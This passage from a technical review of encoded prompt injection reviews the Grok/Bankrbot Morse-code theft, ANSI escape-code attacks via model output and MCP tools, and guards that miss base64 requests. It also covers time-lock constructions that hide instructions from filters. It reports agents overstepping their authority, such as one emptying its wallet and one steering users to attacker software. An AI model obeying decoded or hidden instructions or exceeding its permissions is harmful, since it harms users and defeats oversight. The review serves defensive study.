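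The Morse code may have helped by disguising a payment order that Grok would otherwise have refused to write. None of these accounts reports a test of whether Grok would have repeated the order in plain English, so we don't know whether the encoding was necessary.

According to the AI Incident Database, the attacker asked Grok to translate the message and relay it to Bankrbot. If so, Grok was following a user's request and may not have been injected at all. The clearer failure was in Bankrbot, which treated the translation of a stranger's message as an order from the wallet's owner.

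0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all of Grok's replies, to prevent one language model from passing an injection to another. The developers left this rule out when they rewrote the agent. The rule would have blocked the transfer whatever language or code the order was written in, because it depended on who posted the order. Bankr has since added a stricter version of the rule and pointed wallet owners to a setting that stops the agent from acting on X replies.

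*How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026), a blog post from a company that tests AI agents, treats the encoded injection and the bot's "excessive agency", meaning more power than its task requires, as separate failures. Limiting how much the bot could send, or to whom, would have dealt with the second failure without solving the first. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) makes the same point about a check on payments, which gives the same result however someone persuaded the agent.

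That paper also describes a larger loss that involved no encoding. A stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for cryptocurrency worth about $320, and the agent sent its entire holding of another token, which its operator valued at about $450,000. Reports described this as an error, not an attack. An agent that can empty its own wallet is dangerous even if no one sends it Morse code, and Bankrbot's authority seems to explain more of the May theft than Grok's decoding does.

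### The membership token

The NFT gift is the most uncertain part of the story. Rivera Campos says it gave Grok's wallet permissions that bypassed the normal transfer limits, and BeInCrypto says it switched on the agent's full transfer abilities. *Encoded Prompt Injection* (Mehta, 2026), another security company's blog post, includes the gift in an attack route that it says Bankrbot's own post-mortem confirmed. The Bankr statement that BeInCrypto quotes doesn't mention the gift.

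Bankr's help pages, however, describe the original Club NFTs as commemorative collectibles that don't grant membership, which requires a paid subscription. Bankr may have changed the rule after the theft, or the attacker may have used a different kind of NFT.

If the NFT did unlock transfers, Bankr had a flaw unrelated to language models, because a stranger could increase the powers of someone else's wallet by sending it an NFT without the owner's approval.

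### Trusting text that the model decoded itself

Greshake and colleagues also predicted that attackers would use real encryption once models could run Python programs. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) reports that Grok used its code tool to decrypt instructions from a web page and then followed them.

Adversa, a security company, attributes this to misplaced trust. In its view, a model examines text from a web page with some suspicion but treats the output of a program it has just run as reliable. That is usually sensible, since a program that adds up a column of figures is more likely to get the right total than a model that guesses. But a decoder's output is only as trustworthy as the text that went in. Even if a model is certain it has decrypted a stranger's message correctly, it has no more reason to trust what the message says.

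This explanation is plausible but unproven. Adversa AI claims that the same text would have been less credible in plain form, but it gives no results from a direct comparison and no success rate for Grok. Encryption also hides the text from input filters, which could have produced the same outcome even if the model treated the decrypted text as no more credible. Researchers could test the two explanations separately by turning the filters off and comparing how often a model follows the same harmless instruction when it arrives as page text and as program output.

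Ye and colleagues found that models identify the source of a text largely by its style, which suggests that where the text arrives may matter less than Adversa supposes. Decrypted instructions might therefore succeed because they sound like a user's instructions or the model's own reasoning. Adversa found that this technique became much less effective against Google's Gemini over the summer of 2026, but couldn't tell whether Google had changed the model or its filters.

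### How common are such attacks?

News reports can't establish how often encoded instructions succeed, because they seldom cover failed attempts. CryptoSlate wrote about one Morse code message that worked, but nobody knows how many similar messages Grok had ignored, or how many other bots would have refused the order. Thefts from public blockchains are also unusually visible, while a company whose office assistant leaks an e-mail may never find out. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Obfuscation* lists base64 and ROT13 as ways to hide an injection, but doesn't record how often attackers use them. Controlled tests like those in the previous section can measure success rates, but only for the systems and attacks that researchers choose.

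Microsoft (2026) scanned real e-mail traffic for Unicode tag characters, hoping to find hidden instructions to AI assistants. The first version of the scan kept matching the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain these characters. After Microsoft excluded those emoji, most of the remaining matches were harmless, such as messages altered by security software or sent by researchers running tests.

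On 8 February 2026, the scan flagged about 21,000 messages. The next day it flagged more than 1.3 million, and the numbers stayed high on weekdays for about three months. The researchers read a sample and found phishing e-mails offering business loans, with no instructions to an AI. The sender had put an invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding" so that spam filters wouldn't recognise them. This one campaign accounted for about 96% of the messages that the scan flagged, so the jump in the totals was not evidence of a similar rise in prompt injection by e-mail.

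The sample can't rule out a few real injections among millions of messages, and the scan would have missed anything in base64 or Morse code. But it shows that a count of suspicious characters can greatly overstate the number of attacks on models. The trick also helped the phishers less than its scale suggests. Microsoft says other protections, such as sender reputation checks, flagged more than 99% of the messages without relying on the invisible characters.

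## Do models turn escaped text back into working control codes or markup?

Models can turn escaped text back into working control codes or markup. Grok did something similar when it translated a Morse code message into an order that Bankrbot carried out. A terminal or browser can also act on a model's output, because it responds to certain characters wherever they come from. Coding tools have to correct related mistakes even when nobody is attacking them.

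### Visible and active terminal codes

A terminal is the window in which people type commands and programs print text. Programs change its appearance with ANSI escape codes, short sequences mixed into the text they print. These normally begin with the escape character, byte 27, which is invisible. For example, byte 27 followed by `[31m` turns the text after it red.

Programmers can't easily type byte 27, so in source code they often write it as `\x1b`, where 1b is 27 in hexadecimal. The code for red text therefore has two forms:

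```
escaped    \x1b[31m          byte values 92 120 49 98 91 51 49 109
raw        (byte 27)[31m     byte values 27 91 51 49 109
```

A terminal prints the escaped form as eight ordinary characters, but when it receives the raw form, it prints nothing and switches the text color to red. The word "escape" is confusing here because an ANSI "escape code" is control content, while a backslash escape makes that content inert.

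Models have probably seen the escaped form many times in tutorials on coloured text, and some of the raw form in saved terminal output. If an application removes every byte 27 from a document before a model reads it, the escaped form still gets through, because its eight visible characters don't include that byte. The model may then recognise them as the code for red text and write the raw version, including byte 27, in its reply.

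### Raw codes in a model's output

In November 2024, the security researcher Leon Derczynski reported that many language models can emit the raw escape character. Johann Rehberger built on this finding the next month. His *Terminal DiLLMa*, published on Embrace The Red, describes a small command-line program that sent a file or web page to a version of GPT-4o and printed the summary. When the page contained an attacker's instructions, the reply changed the colour of the user's text, moved the cursor, cleared the screen and made the terminal beep.

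Rehberger discovered only late in his testing that models can also read raw codes. Using them made the attack more reliable because the model only had to copy them from the page. In his earlier successes, the model presumably produced byte 27 from an escaped form or a description instead of copying it. He gives no success rate, but says that some demonstrations took several attempts.

Depending on the terminal, control codes in a model's reply could do more than change colours. They could hide text, put a command on the user's clipboard or show a link whose address contained private data from the conversation. Apple's Terminal had a flaw that could leak data without a click, by making the computer look up an internet address that the attacker controlled. David Leadbeater described the flaw in 2023, and it still worked when Rehberger tried it.

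The harm depends on the terminal as well as the model. The terminal in VS Code, a popular code editor, asked the user to confirm before it opened a link. Most terminals Rehberger tested removed the final line break from text placed on the clipboard, which stopped a pasted command from running immediately, but some didn't. None of these features is new, and MITRE traces attacks with escape codes back to at least 1994.

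### Codes from outside tools

In April 2025, the security company Trail of Bits tested Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding assistant, which can connect to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to the company's *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP*, version 0.2.76 didn't filter escape codes from the tools' descriptions or output. A malicious tool could therefore return an instruction that the model read but the terminal didn't show. In one demonstration, the model followed such an instruction and advised the user to download software from the attacker's server.

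The tool supplied the raw codes in this test, so the test isn't evidence that Claude generates them. It does show that filtering only the model's replies would miss some codes, because a coding assistant also prints text from its tools. The model reads the hidden text but the user can't see it, as with the invisible Unicode characters in the previous section.

Trail of Bits doesn't report whether Anthropic has changed this behaviour, and version 0.2.76 is far too old to show how Claude Code behaves now. Some other developers have made fixes. In *fix(tui): escape ANSI escape sequences and control characters in tool*, Bagabas changed the coding agent Crush to escape control codes in tool content before displaying it. Crush adds its own styling after escaping the content, so it can still use colour without activating colour codes from the tool.

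A flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, let escape codes in tool metadata change what users saw in messages asking them to approve an action. OSV's *CVE-2026-35651* (2026) rates the flaw medium severity (5.3 out of 10) and lists the affected versions as 2026.2.13 through 2026.3.24. That score seems low for an agent that relies on human approval as its main safeguard, because the user may approve something different from what the screen shows.

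Removing escape codes only from the text on screen can mislead the user. MITRE lists a JavaScript application that stripped the codes from a file name in its permission dialog but left them in the name it actually used, so the user could grant access to the wrong file. Printing the codes as visible characters avoids this, because the user can see that the name contains something odd and the terminal doesn't act on them. Embrace The Red recommends caret notation, which writes a control character as a caret followed by the character 64 places later in the ASCII table. Byte 27 becomes `^[`, because 27 + 64 = 91, the number for an opening square bracket.

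### Tests for escaped and raw codes

garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for security weaknesses, checks separately for escaped codes, raw codes and tokens that contain raw codes. The first two checks try to get a model to print the codes. The third examines the tokeniser without asking the model anything. It is off by default and works only with certain types of model loaded through Hugging Face's software.

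AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, includes test results for two small open models. Essential AI's Rnj-1-instruct failed 36 of 51 attempts in the test for escaped codes and 12 of 58 in the test for raw codes. Google's Gemma 3n E4B failed 19 of 58 attempts in the raw-code test.

Of the failures garak counts, raw codes are more serious than escaped ones because they can affect the terminal without further decoding. A good programming assistant ought to write `\x1b[31m` when someone asks how to print red text, and the terminal will display it harmlessly. garak counts escaped output because it suggests that the model could produce raw codes, and because another program might decode it. The percentages come from prompts designed to elicit codes, so they don't measure how often a hostile web page would succeed.

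If n is the number of tokens containing raw codes, the tokeniser check gives a score of

1 / (n + 1)

A tokeniser scores 1 if it has no such tokens, 0.5 if it has one, and 0.1 if it has nine. The score doesn't measure how likely the model is to emit a code, since even a model with a perfect score could produce one by combining several tokens.

### Filtering the output or changing the tokeniser

On 30 April 2026, MITRE revised *CWE-150*, its catalogue entry on control sequences, to cover language models. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA had suggested the additions. MITRE recommends two measures and rates them very differently.

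Neutralising or stripping the codes before the output reaches the terminal is rated "High". MITRE suggests allowing only printable characters and chosen kinds of whitespace. Trail of Bits suggests a simpler rule of replacing every byte 27 with a placeholder. MITRE's rule covers more, because some control characters don't use byte 27. For example, one of Rehberger's tests removed text from the screen with backspaces, which a filter for byte 27 would miss.

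Whitespace needs some care too. MITRE advises developers to choose deliberately which characters to allow, and gives carriage returns and newlines as examples of ones they might allow. On most terminals, a carriage return moves the cursor to the start of the line, where new text can overwrite the old text. An application that prints ordinary paragraphs could do without carriage returns.

The other measure is to keep escape codes out of the tokeniser's vocabulary, either by removing them from the tokeniser's training text or by deleting their entries. MITRE doesn't expect this to make answers much worse, even for questions about terminal colours. That seems right, because the model could still explain a code in its escaped form. But MITRE rates the measure "Limited", since an attacker might still get the model to assemble a code from several tokens.

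Many tokenisers have a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, so they can represent any input. If a developer deletes the token for the complete red-text code, the model can still write byte 27 and then `[31m`. Also deleting the token for byte 27 would block this, but then the tokeniser couldn't represent every input.

A model that can run programs doesn't need the token. Rehberger found that Gemini produced unusual characters more reliably with its code tool, because a short program can print byte 27 exactly. In the Trail of Bits test, the codes came from an outside tool, so changing Claude's tokeniser wouldn't have kept them off the screen. A filter just before the terminal catches codes from any of these sources.

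Escape codes remain a problem in software generally. By October 2026, 156 published vulnerabilities referred to MITRE's entry. Most of MITRE's own examples concern ordinary programs such as mail clients and log viewers, so the total is weak evidence about language models.

### Model output in web pages

Browsers have the same problem with HTML. OWASP calls the general weakness improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to another program without checking or escaping it properly. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre says this can be like giving users indirect access to functions they shouldn't control, because users can influence what the model writes. A browser might run a script from the output, a database might run an altered query, and a shell might run a command.

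Suppose a shop's website stores a review as `&lt;b&gt;hello&lt;/b&gt;` and asks a model to summarise the reviews. The model may decode the entities and quote the review as `<b>hello</b>`. The summary is new text, so the site has to escape it again before putting it into a page. The Isle of Man centre advises developers to encode output for the place where they will use it.

Chat interfaces make this harder because some of the model's formatting has to work. Models often write in Markdown, a simple notation in which asterisks mark emphasis and square brackets mark links, and the interface converts it to HTML. If the interface escaped every special character, the reader would see asterisks and brackets instead of formatting. Developers have to decide which formatting to allow, and a permitted link can still carry private data in its address. Embrace The Red compares the terminal's clickable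 links with the Markdown links that have leaked data from web applications.

One programmer ran into a harmless version of the problem while using a web-based assistant to write Delphi code. Delphi's documentation comments use a `<summary>` tag, which is also the name of an HTML element. The interface turned the model's `<summary>` tag into the HTML element, although it displayed other tags such as `<param>` correctly. When the programmer told the model to escape the tag, the page showed the literal text `&lt;summary&gt;`. A model can't reliably choose how many times to escape text if it doesn't know how the interface will process its answer, so the interface's own code should do the escaping.

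Escaping also works only when the output is supposed to be data. If a model is meant to write a shell command, escaping the whole command would break it. For these uses, the Isle of Man centre advises developers never to run the output automatically, to require human approval for risky actions, and to limit what the model's tools can do.

### Code inside JSON

Coding tools provide the best evidence that models lose count of escaping layers without an attacker. Many tools ask a model to return code in JSON, so that ordinary software can find the file name, the code and any other fields. JSON requires a backslash before each quotation mark and each backslash in the code, and the code may already contain escapes of its own. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, a post from the makers of a coding assistant, uses a line of Python that prints a Windows path:

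```
on the screen    On Windows use "C:\"
in Python        print("On Windows use \"C:\\\"")
in JSON          "print(\"On Windows use \\\"C:\\\\\\\"\")"
```

The screen shows one backslash, but the Python code has four and the JSON has 12. Leaving out any of them would change the result or break the code. An ordinary program adds the extra backslashes by applying a rule to each character, while a model has to predict them token by token.

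Aider tested the effect on working code in August 2024. Willison (2024), in *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*, reports the average pass rates over five runs:

| Model | Code in Markdown | Code in JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder V2 | 60.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 60.8% | 57.6% |

In Markdown, the model puts a marker before and after the code and doesn't need to escape anything inside. All four models did better this way, though the difference for the May version of GPT-4o was tiny.

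OpenAI also offered a strict mode, which forces the model's output to follow a given JSON structure. The August version of GPT-4o scored 56.9% in this mode, slightly below its score with ordinary JSON, though Willison notes that the difference may not be statistically significant. It isn't surprising that strict mode didn't help, because a JSON string with too many or too few backslashes can still be valid JSON. The error appears only when a program extracts the code and tries to run it.

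Escaping probably doesn't account for the whole loss. In an earlier test, Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* found that complicated output formats also made GPT models write worse code, perhaps because they paid less attention to the programming problem. The pass rates don't separate this effect from escaping errors. A newer study, summarised in the University of Waterloo's *Top AI coding tools make mistakes one in four times*, found frequent errors in structured output but doesn't isolate escaping either.

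### Too many escapes

The Zed code editor includes a test, *grep_params_escapement.rs*, that has a model search for files containing `<` or `>`. The test fails if the model writes the search pattern with HTML entities. The search tool doesn't decode entities, so it would look for the literal characters `&lt;` and miss the files the user wanted.

Claude Opus 4 passed 89% of the time. The rate rose to 92% when the developers changed the system prompt and to at least 97% when they changed the tool's description. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini passed every time without these changes. Clearer instructions made the error less common, but the developers still couldn't be sure that a given call was free of it.

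Backslashes cause similar trouble. A developer on Google's forum reported in *Function call string property is double escaped* that Gemini returned program code with `\\n` where the developer expected `\n`. Decoding the string then produced a backslash and the letter n instead of a line break. The developer worked around this by replacing every such pair with a line break.

That workaround is a guess. In the notation of the first section, a model that escapes text x twice produces E(E(x)), and a program that decodes it once gets

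D(E(E(x))) = E(x)

The program could apply D again to recover x, but E(x) might be the text somebody wanted. C++ programmers normally write a line break in a quoted string as the characters `\n`. Converting them to an actual line break splits the string across two lines and stops the program from compiling. The decoded text looks the same whether the model wrote the backslash and n by mistake or correctly.

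### Tools that repair the output

Some coding tools try to repair a model's escaping automatically. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, had a step that unescaped text before saving it to a file. In June 2026, amelidev reported in *fix(core-tools): resolve Jupyter Notebook and JSON corruption in write_file* that this step was corrupting JSON files and notebooks, which need their backslashes. If a JSON file contains `"She said \"hello\""`, removing the backslashes leaves quotation marks that end the string too early.

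The proposed fix would skip the repair for files with certain extensions. An automated reviewer then kept finding more formats that would need the same exemption, including YAML, TOML, Java properties files, XML and CSV. Source code uses backslashes too, so even a complete list of data formats wouldn't make the repair safe.

A tool can make a better guess when it edits an existing file. The model usually supplies the old text and its replacement, and the tool searches the file for the old text. *fix(agent-core): improve Edit tool backslash handling and error diagnostics* (LifeJiggy, 2026) proposed that Kimi Code, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, try removing extra backslashes only if it can't find the old text as written. The file then provides some evidence about which version the model meant, which the tool doesn't have when it creates a new file.

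Sometimes the model copies escaped text correctly, but the tool that reads its output wrongly decodes it. indiesewell reported such a case in Roo Code, a coding assistant. Roo Code received edits from Claude Sonnet 4 in XML, and its parser converted HTML entities to ordinary characters. If the file contained `&amp;` and the model copied it exactly, the parser changed it to `&`, so Roo Code couldn't find the text to replace.

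OpenClaw provides the most direct example of a tool making escaped output active. Commands from xAI's Grok models contained HTML entities and failed in the shell. In early 2026, *fix(agents): decode HTML entities in xAI/Grok tool call arguments*, by Sid-Qin and shakkernerd, made the agent decode the entities before running the command. For example, `&amp;&amp;` became `&&`, which tells a shell to run a second command if the first succeeds. The change doesn't establish whether Grok generated the entities or xAI's software added them.

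The repair applied to all text that Grok sent to any tool, including text meant to contain entities. If a user asked for a web page explaining the tag for bold type, Grok might correctly write `&lt;b&gt;`, and OpenClaw would change it to `<b>`. The code also decoded `&amp;` before the other entities, so text that Grok had escaped twice could lose both layers in one pass. Any safety check on shell commands needs to come after this repair, because input should be canonicalised before it is validated.

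## Can a filter decode the text before the model does?

A filter can decode text in the formats its developers expect, and doing so can turn a guard that misses nearly every base64 request into one that blocks nearly all of them. But developers can't list every format a model can read, and much encoded text is harmless. Two mathematical results rule out a perfect filter under certain assumptions, although neither shows that common encodings must get past a filter. Guards that also check the model's reply or its internal activity avoid part of the problem.

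### What two guards blocked

Zhang and colleagues, who looked for signs of decoding inside two small open guards, also recorded which requests the guards blocked. They gave Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard the same 100 harmful requests in each of 19 encodings. The prompt named the encoding but didn't ask the guard to decode anything. Some of the results were:

| Encoding | Blocked by Llama Guard 3 | Blocked by WildGuard |
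|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 0 | 0 |
| Unicode escapes | 0 | 0 |
| ROT13 | 2 | 0 |
| Invisible characters between letters | 83 | 71 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 92 | 75 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 0 |

Both guards blocked nearly all of these requests in plain English. But in each of the 12 formats that replace every letter, including base64, hexadecimal and Morse code, they blocked at most two. They did much better with light disguises, though not consistently. WildGuard blocked none of the requests written in full-width letters, the wide versions of Latin letters used alongside Chinese and Japanese.

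A guard's failure to read an encoding matters if the model behind the guard can read it, as large models can with base64. Zhang and colleagues cite research confirming that some production guards have this gap.

### Decoding before checking

The classical remedy is to convert the input to a standard form before validating it. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to Llama Guard. It first tries to decode a prompt as base64. If that fails, it checks whether the prompt is in Zulu, a language attackers have used to get past guards trained in English, and translates it if so. Otherwise it tries every Caesar shift and keeps the first result that a language detector identifies as English. Llama Guard then checks the decoded text.

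The researchers also fine-tuned Llama Guard on 940 jailbreaks and tested it on harmful prompts disguised in ten ways. The share of prompts blocked rose from 2.55% to 98.74% for base64 and from 4.84% to 84.91% for the Caesar cipher.

The decoder accounts for only part of the improvement. Across the ten disguises, Llama Guard blocked 57.65% of prompts by itself, 76.23% with the decoder, 92.31% with fine-tuning and 94.05% with both. Only three of the ten disguises contained anything to decode, so these averages understate the decoder's value for encoded text. Yang and colleagues don't report how much the decoder and fine-tuning each contributed on base64 alone.

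Fine-tuning may also have taught the guard to treat base64 itself as a sign of harm, since every training example was a jailbreak labelled unsafe. The test couldn't reveal this because its 2,000 safe prompts were all unencoded, and nobody measured how often harmless questions in base64 trigger false alarms. On the unencoded prompts, the reported scores imply false alarm rates of about 0.1% with the decoder alone and 1% with both parts.

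The decoder adds little time. Base64 decoding added 0.2 milliseconds to the 333 that the fine-tuned guard needed. Decoding the Caesar cipher added 37 milliseconds, because the program has to run the language detector after each shift.

### What should the filter decode?

Base64 text has no marker that identifies it. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that looks for any four characters in a row from the base64 alphabet, which includes all the ordinary letters. The word "lamp" matches, and a decoder turns it into the bytes 149, 169 and 169, which aren't readable text. The detector in *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) is stricter. It decodes a prompt only if the prompt is long enough, consists mostly of base64 characters and decodes without an error, but it handles only base64.

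*Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026) uses a stricter rule to find personal data in web traffic. Its program tries base64 decoding only on strings that match a narrow pattern, and keeps the result only if most of it is printable text. It also keeps the original, which is wise because decoding can damage ordinary text. For example, web forms often use a plus sign for a space, so the program converts plus signs to spaces where appropriate. A guard that did this to a question about C++ would turn "C++" into the letter C followed by two spaces.

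A guard can guess more freely than the repair tools in the previous section because it can decode a copy and leave the original alone. But decoding a copy weakens the classical guarantee that ordinary software gets by validating the standard form and then using that same form. If a guard passes the original on, the model decodes it separately and may get a different result, as it can with damaged base64. Passing on the decoded copy would avoid this, but then the model couldn't tell a user why a string fails to decode.

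The guard also has to let through a lot of harmless encoded text. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) includes examples of requests that a guard should allow, such as decoding "Hello World" from base64 or explaining why a space becomes `%20` in a web address. Encoded text is also common in software. *CASHEWS* (2026) describes a program that prepares source code for a language model to check for malware. Its decoding step activated on 89.1% of files, so a filter that blocked everything it could decode would be useless there.

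### How many layers?

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that an input scanner could detect instructions written with HTML entities, look-alike letters or invisible characters, but needed extra decoders for base64 and URL encoding. For text with several layers of encoding, it recommends running the decoders repeatedly until the text stops changing, with a scan after every pass. The paper didn't test this method.

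The procedure is bound to finish if the only formats are base64, percent-encoding and HTML entities, because each successful pass makes the text shorter. Letter ciphers are different. A program that kept applying ROT13 would switch back and forth between two texts and never finish. Developers have to set a maximum depth. If the guard has k decoders and allows d layers, the number of possible sequences is

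k + k² + … + kᵈ

Ten decoders can be combined in 1,110 different sequences of up to three layers. Most would fail quickly on ordinary text, but a letter cipher never fails, because it turns any sentence into another string of letters. The filter then has to check whether that string means anything.

*CASHEWS* describes a decoding loop that stopped too soon. A malicious package contained code that was compressed and then encoded in base64. The loop couldn't undo both steps, so the program replaced the unreadable passage with an abbreviation. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model checking the package, then raised its malice score from 0.3 to 0.9. In this case, the surrounding code revealed that the package was malicious, and the encoded text had only been a distraction.

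*ClawGuard* (2026) also doesn't need to decode everything. It converts an agent's shell commands to a standard form before applying its rules, and asks the user to approve any command that looks substantially disguised. This seems reasonable for shell commands, which agents rarely have a good reason to disguise, but it would be irritating in a chat about base64, where users have good reason to include encoded text.

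Guards on a model's output have the same trouble with unfamiliar formats. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) found that a guard which normalised outgoing text failed every time on an encoding its designers hadn't anticipated. Developers also can't simply reuse one model's list of encodings for another, since most of Erziev's obscure Unicode encodings worked on only one of two Claude models.

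### Counting characters per token

A filter can sometimes tell that text is encoded without knowing how to decode it. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, do this with the model's tokeniser. A common kind of tokeniser is built by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. Common words end up as single tokens. Encoded words are rare in the sample, so the tokeniser has to assemble them from short pieces. The filter calculates

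characters per token = number of characters ÷ number of tokens

and flags text that falls below a threshold, which is 2.92 for GPT-4o's tokeniser.

"The meeting is at noon." has 23 characters. A tokeniser with a token for each word and for the full stop splits it into six, which gives 3.8 characters per token, so the sentence passes. In base64 the same sentence has 32 characters. The filter would flag it if the tokeniser needed 11 tokens or more, since 32 ÷ 11 is 2.91. Zychlinski and Kainan give measured figures for a longer passage, from a speech by Martin Luther King:

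| Version | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 613 | 128 | 4.79 |
| Caesar cipher | 613 | 294 | 2.09 |

The researchers tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets. More than half came from two datasets, one about the computer game Dota 2 and the other about a science exhibit. The rest included ethical dilemmas and prompts for evaluating language models. They wrote every prompt in five encodings: base64, binary, a Caesar cipher with a shift of three, reversed text and leetspeak (which replaces some letters with similar-looking digits). With four tokenisers, the filter distinguished plain prompts from encoded ones with 99.1% to 99.8% accuracy, depending on the encoding.

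Zychlinski and Kainan don't report a separate false alarm rate, but their accuracy figures limit how high it could be. On equal numbers of plain and base64-encoded prompts, the filter was 99.6% accurate with GPT-4o's tokeniser. If all the errors were plain prompts wrongly flagged as encoded, the false alarm rate would be twice 0.4%, or 0.8%. The true rate is probably close to that. Accuracy was also 99.6% for binary, leetspeak and the Caesar cipher, as one would expect if the filter caught nearly all the encoded prompts and made the same mistakes on the plain ones each time.

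A false alarm rate of 0.8% would be a nuisance at scale. If one message in 1,000 is an encoded attack and the filter catches every one, a million messages would produce 1,000 correct detections and about 8,000 false alarms. The rate could also be different in real traffic, which contains more text such as source code and product numbers than these datasets do.

The accuracy figures also count flagging a harmless encoded prompt as a success. The filter detects encoding, not harm, so it would flag the request to decode "Hello World" if the window it checked included the base64. Using the filter to trigger a slower check would do less damage than using it to refuse prompts.

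Chinese and Arabic are difficult for the filter because ordinary text in these languages has few characters per token. The researchers use a second tokeniser, from the older model GPT-2, to recognise such text, but they don't consider encoded text in those languages. For prompts that mix plain and encoded text, they suggest checking a few tokens at a time. They show an example with a window of five tokens but give no false alarm rate for it.

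### A code the filter doesn't know

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) proved in *LLM Censorship* that a filter that sees only a model's output can't be certain what the output means to the user. They call such filtering censorship. Let g be a reversible code, so that anyone who knows g can recover a text m from g(m). The proof assumes that the model can apply any such code a user describes, and that if m is forbidden, g(m) is also forbidden whenever the user knows how to decode it.

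Suppose a censor has to stop a model from revealing "The party is on Friday" but may allow "The soup is hot". The user and the model could use a code that swaps these sentences. When the censor sees "The soup is hot", it might be a remark about lunch or it might be the secret, and nothing in the sentence settles which. A censor that wants to be certain has to block it. The same goes for any other permitted sentence, because there is always some code that exchanges it for a forbidden one. If P is the set of permitted outputs and Σⁿ is the set of all texts up to length n, then

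P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

The censor must block everything or allow everything.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a filter can still be useful. Few people who are told "the soup is hot" have agreed on a code beforehand, so a filter that allows the sentence will nearly always be right. The theorem also assumes that the censor doesn't know g. If g is base64, the filter can decode the output and check it.

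Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models might make mistakes when they apply a code. But a model with tools for running programs can apply one exactly, and such tools are now common, so their first assumption is more realistic than it was in 2023. Defenders can make better use of another gap in the argument. The user has to tell the model which code to use, normally in the prompt, and a guard that reads the prompt as well as the reply may see the explanation. The researchers note that their result on outputs doesn't cover such guards, or guards that use the model's internal activity.

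For inputs, the argument relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable. Since a prompt can contain a program, no filter can correctly judge every prompt. Strictly, this applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A practical filter could also refuse programs that it can't analyse, but it would then refuse some acceptable ones.

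### A puzzle the filter can't solve in time

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that check the prompt and run much faster than the model. Developers usually want fast filters because slow ones add cost and delay to every request.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve quickly. In the best-known version, the solver takes a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The answer is

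r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two primes, p and q. Without the primes, the only known way is to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The creator knows p and q and can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). With tiny numbers it looks like this:

```
p = 5, q = 11, so n = 55 and (p - 1)(q - 1) = 40
r = 2, t = 10

solver      2, 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16     (ten squarings)
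creator     2^10 = 1024, which leaves 24 when divided by 40
            2^24 leaves 16 when divided by 55
```

Both get 16. If t were a million, the solver would need a million squarings, but the creator's exponent would still be below 40. In a real puzzle the primes are so large that nobody can work them out from n.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful prompt with the solution to such a puzzle. The result looks like random bits, which the attacker uses to make the random choices in writing an innocent-looking prompt. Ball and colleagues construct a model that recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle and obeys the hidden prompt. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

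The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe. It also requires innocent prompts to be varied enough to hide the bits, and the filter to be significantly faster than the model, with no access to the model's internals. Most importantly, it concerns a model that the researchers designed for the purpose. They prove only that such a model exists for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, and an ordinary chatbot doesn't search a polite question for a puzzle hidden in the choice of words.

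Ball and colleagues accept that their model may seem contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. They cite the theft of over $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. This history is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence about existing chatbots. Their conclusion that external filters can't make AI systems safe goes further than the theorem, which shows only that no fast prompt filter can work for every possible model.

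Unlike a time-lock puzzle, base64 is quick to decode. Decoding it took Yang and colleagues' guard less than a thousandth of its total running time. So when a guard misses a base64 request, it is because nobody equipped it to decode base64.

### A guard as capable as the model

If the filter has as much time as the model, it can solve the puzzle too, and the theorem no longer applies. Ball and colleagues object that developers could then use the filter in place of the model, and would have to make sure the filter was safe. But a filter only has to classify text, which is easier to test than answering any request. Cost is a more serious obstacle. Developers could save money by running a large filter only on suspicious prompts, but in the theorem's setting a fast first check couldn't identify them.

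The researchers also prove versions in which the model holds a secret key for reading the attacker's messages, and even a much slower filter fails. Someone would have to build or train the model to cooperate with attackers, so these versions apply to sabotaged models rather than to encoded text in general.

A guard may be able to decode a harmful request and still not block it. Zhang and colleagues found evidence of this in requests with invisible characters between the letters. For about eight of 100 harmful requests with Llama Guard and seven with WildGuard, a probe detected harmful content in the guard's internal activity, but the guard labelled the request safe. These estimates are rough, ranging from 2 to 16 for Llama Guard and from 2 to 14 for WildGuard depending on how the researchers split their data. More safety training might fix these failures, but a guard that can't decode the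 text at all needs a decoder or a more capable underlying model.

### Checking the reply as well

If a model answers an encoded request in plain English, a guard can catch the answer without decoding the request. Attackers therefore often ask for a disguised answer too. A guard can decode some disguises, such as base64, without seeing the prompt, but others rely on new meanings that the prompt gives to ordinary words, as in the soup example.

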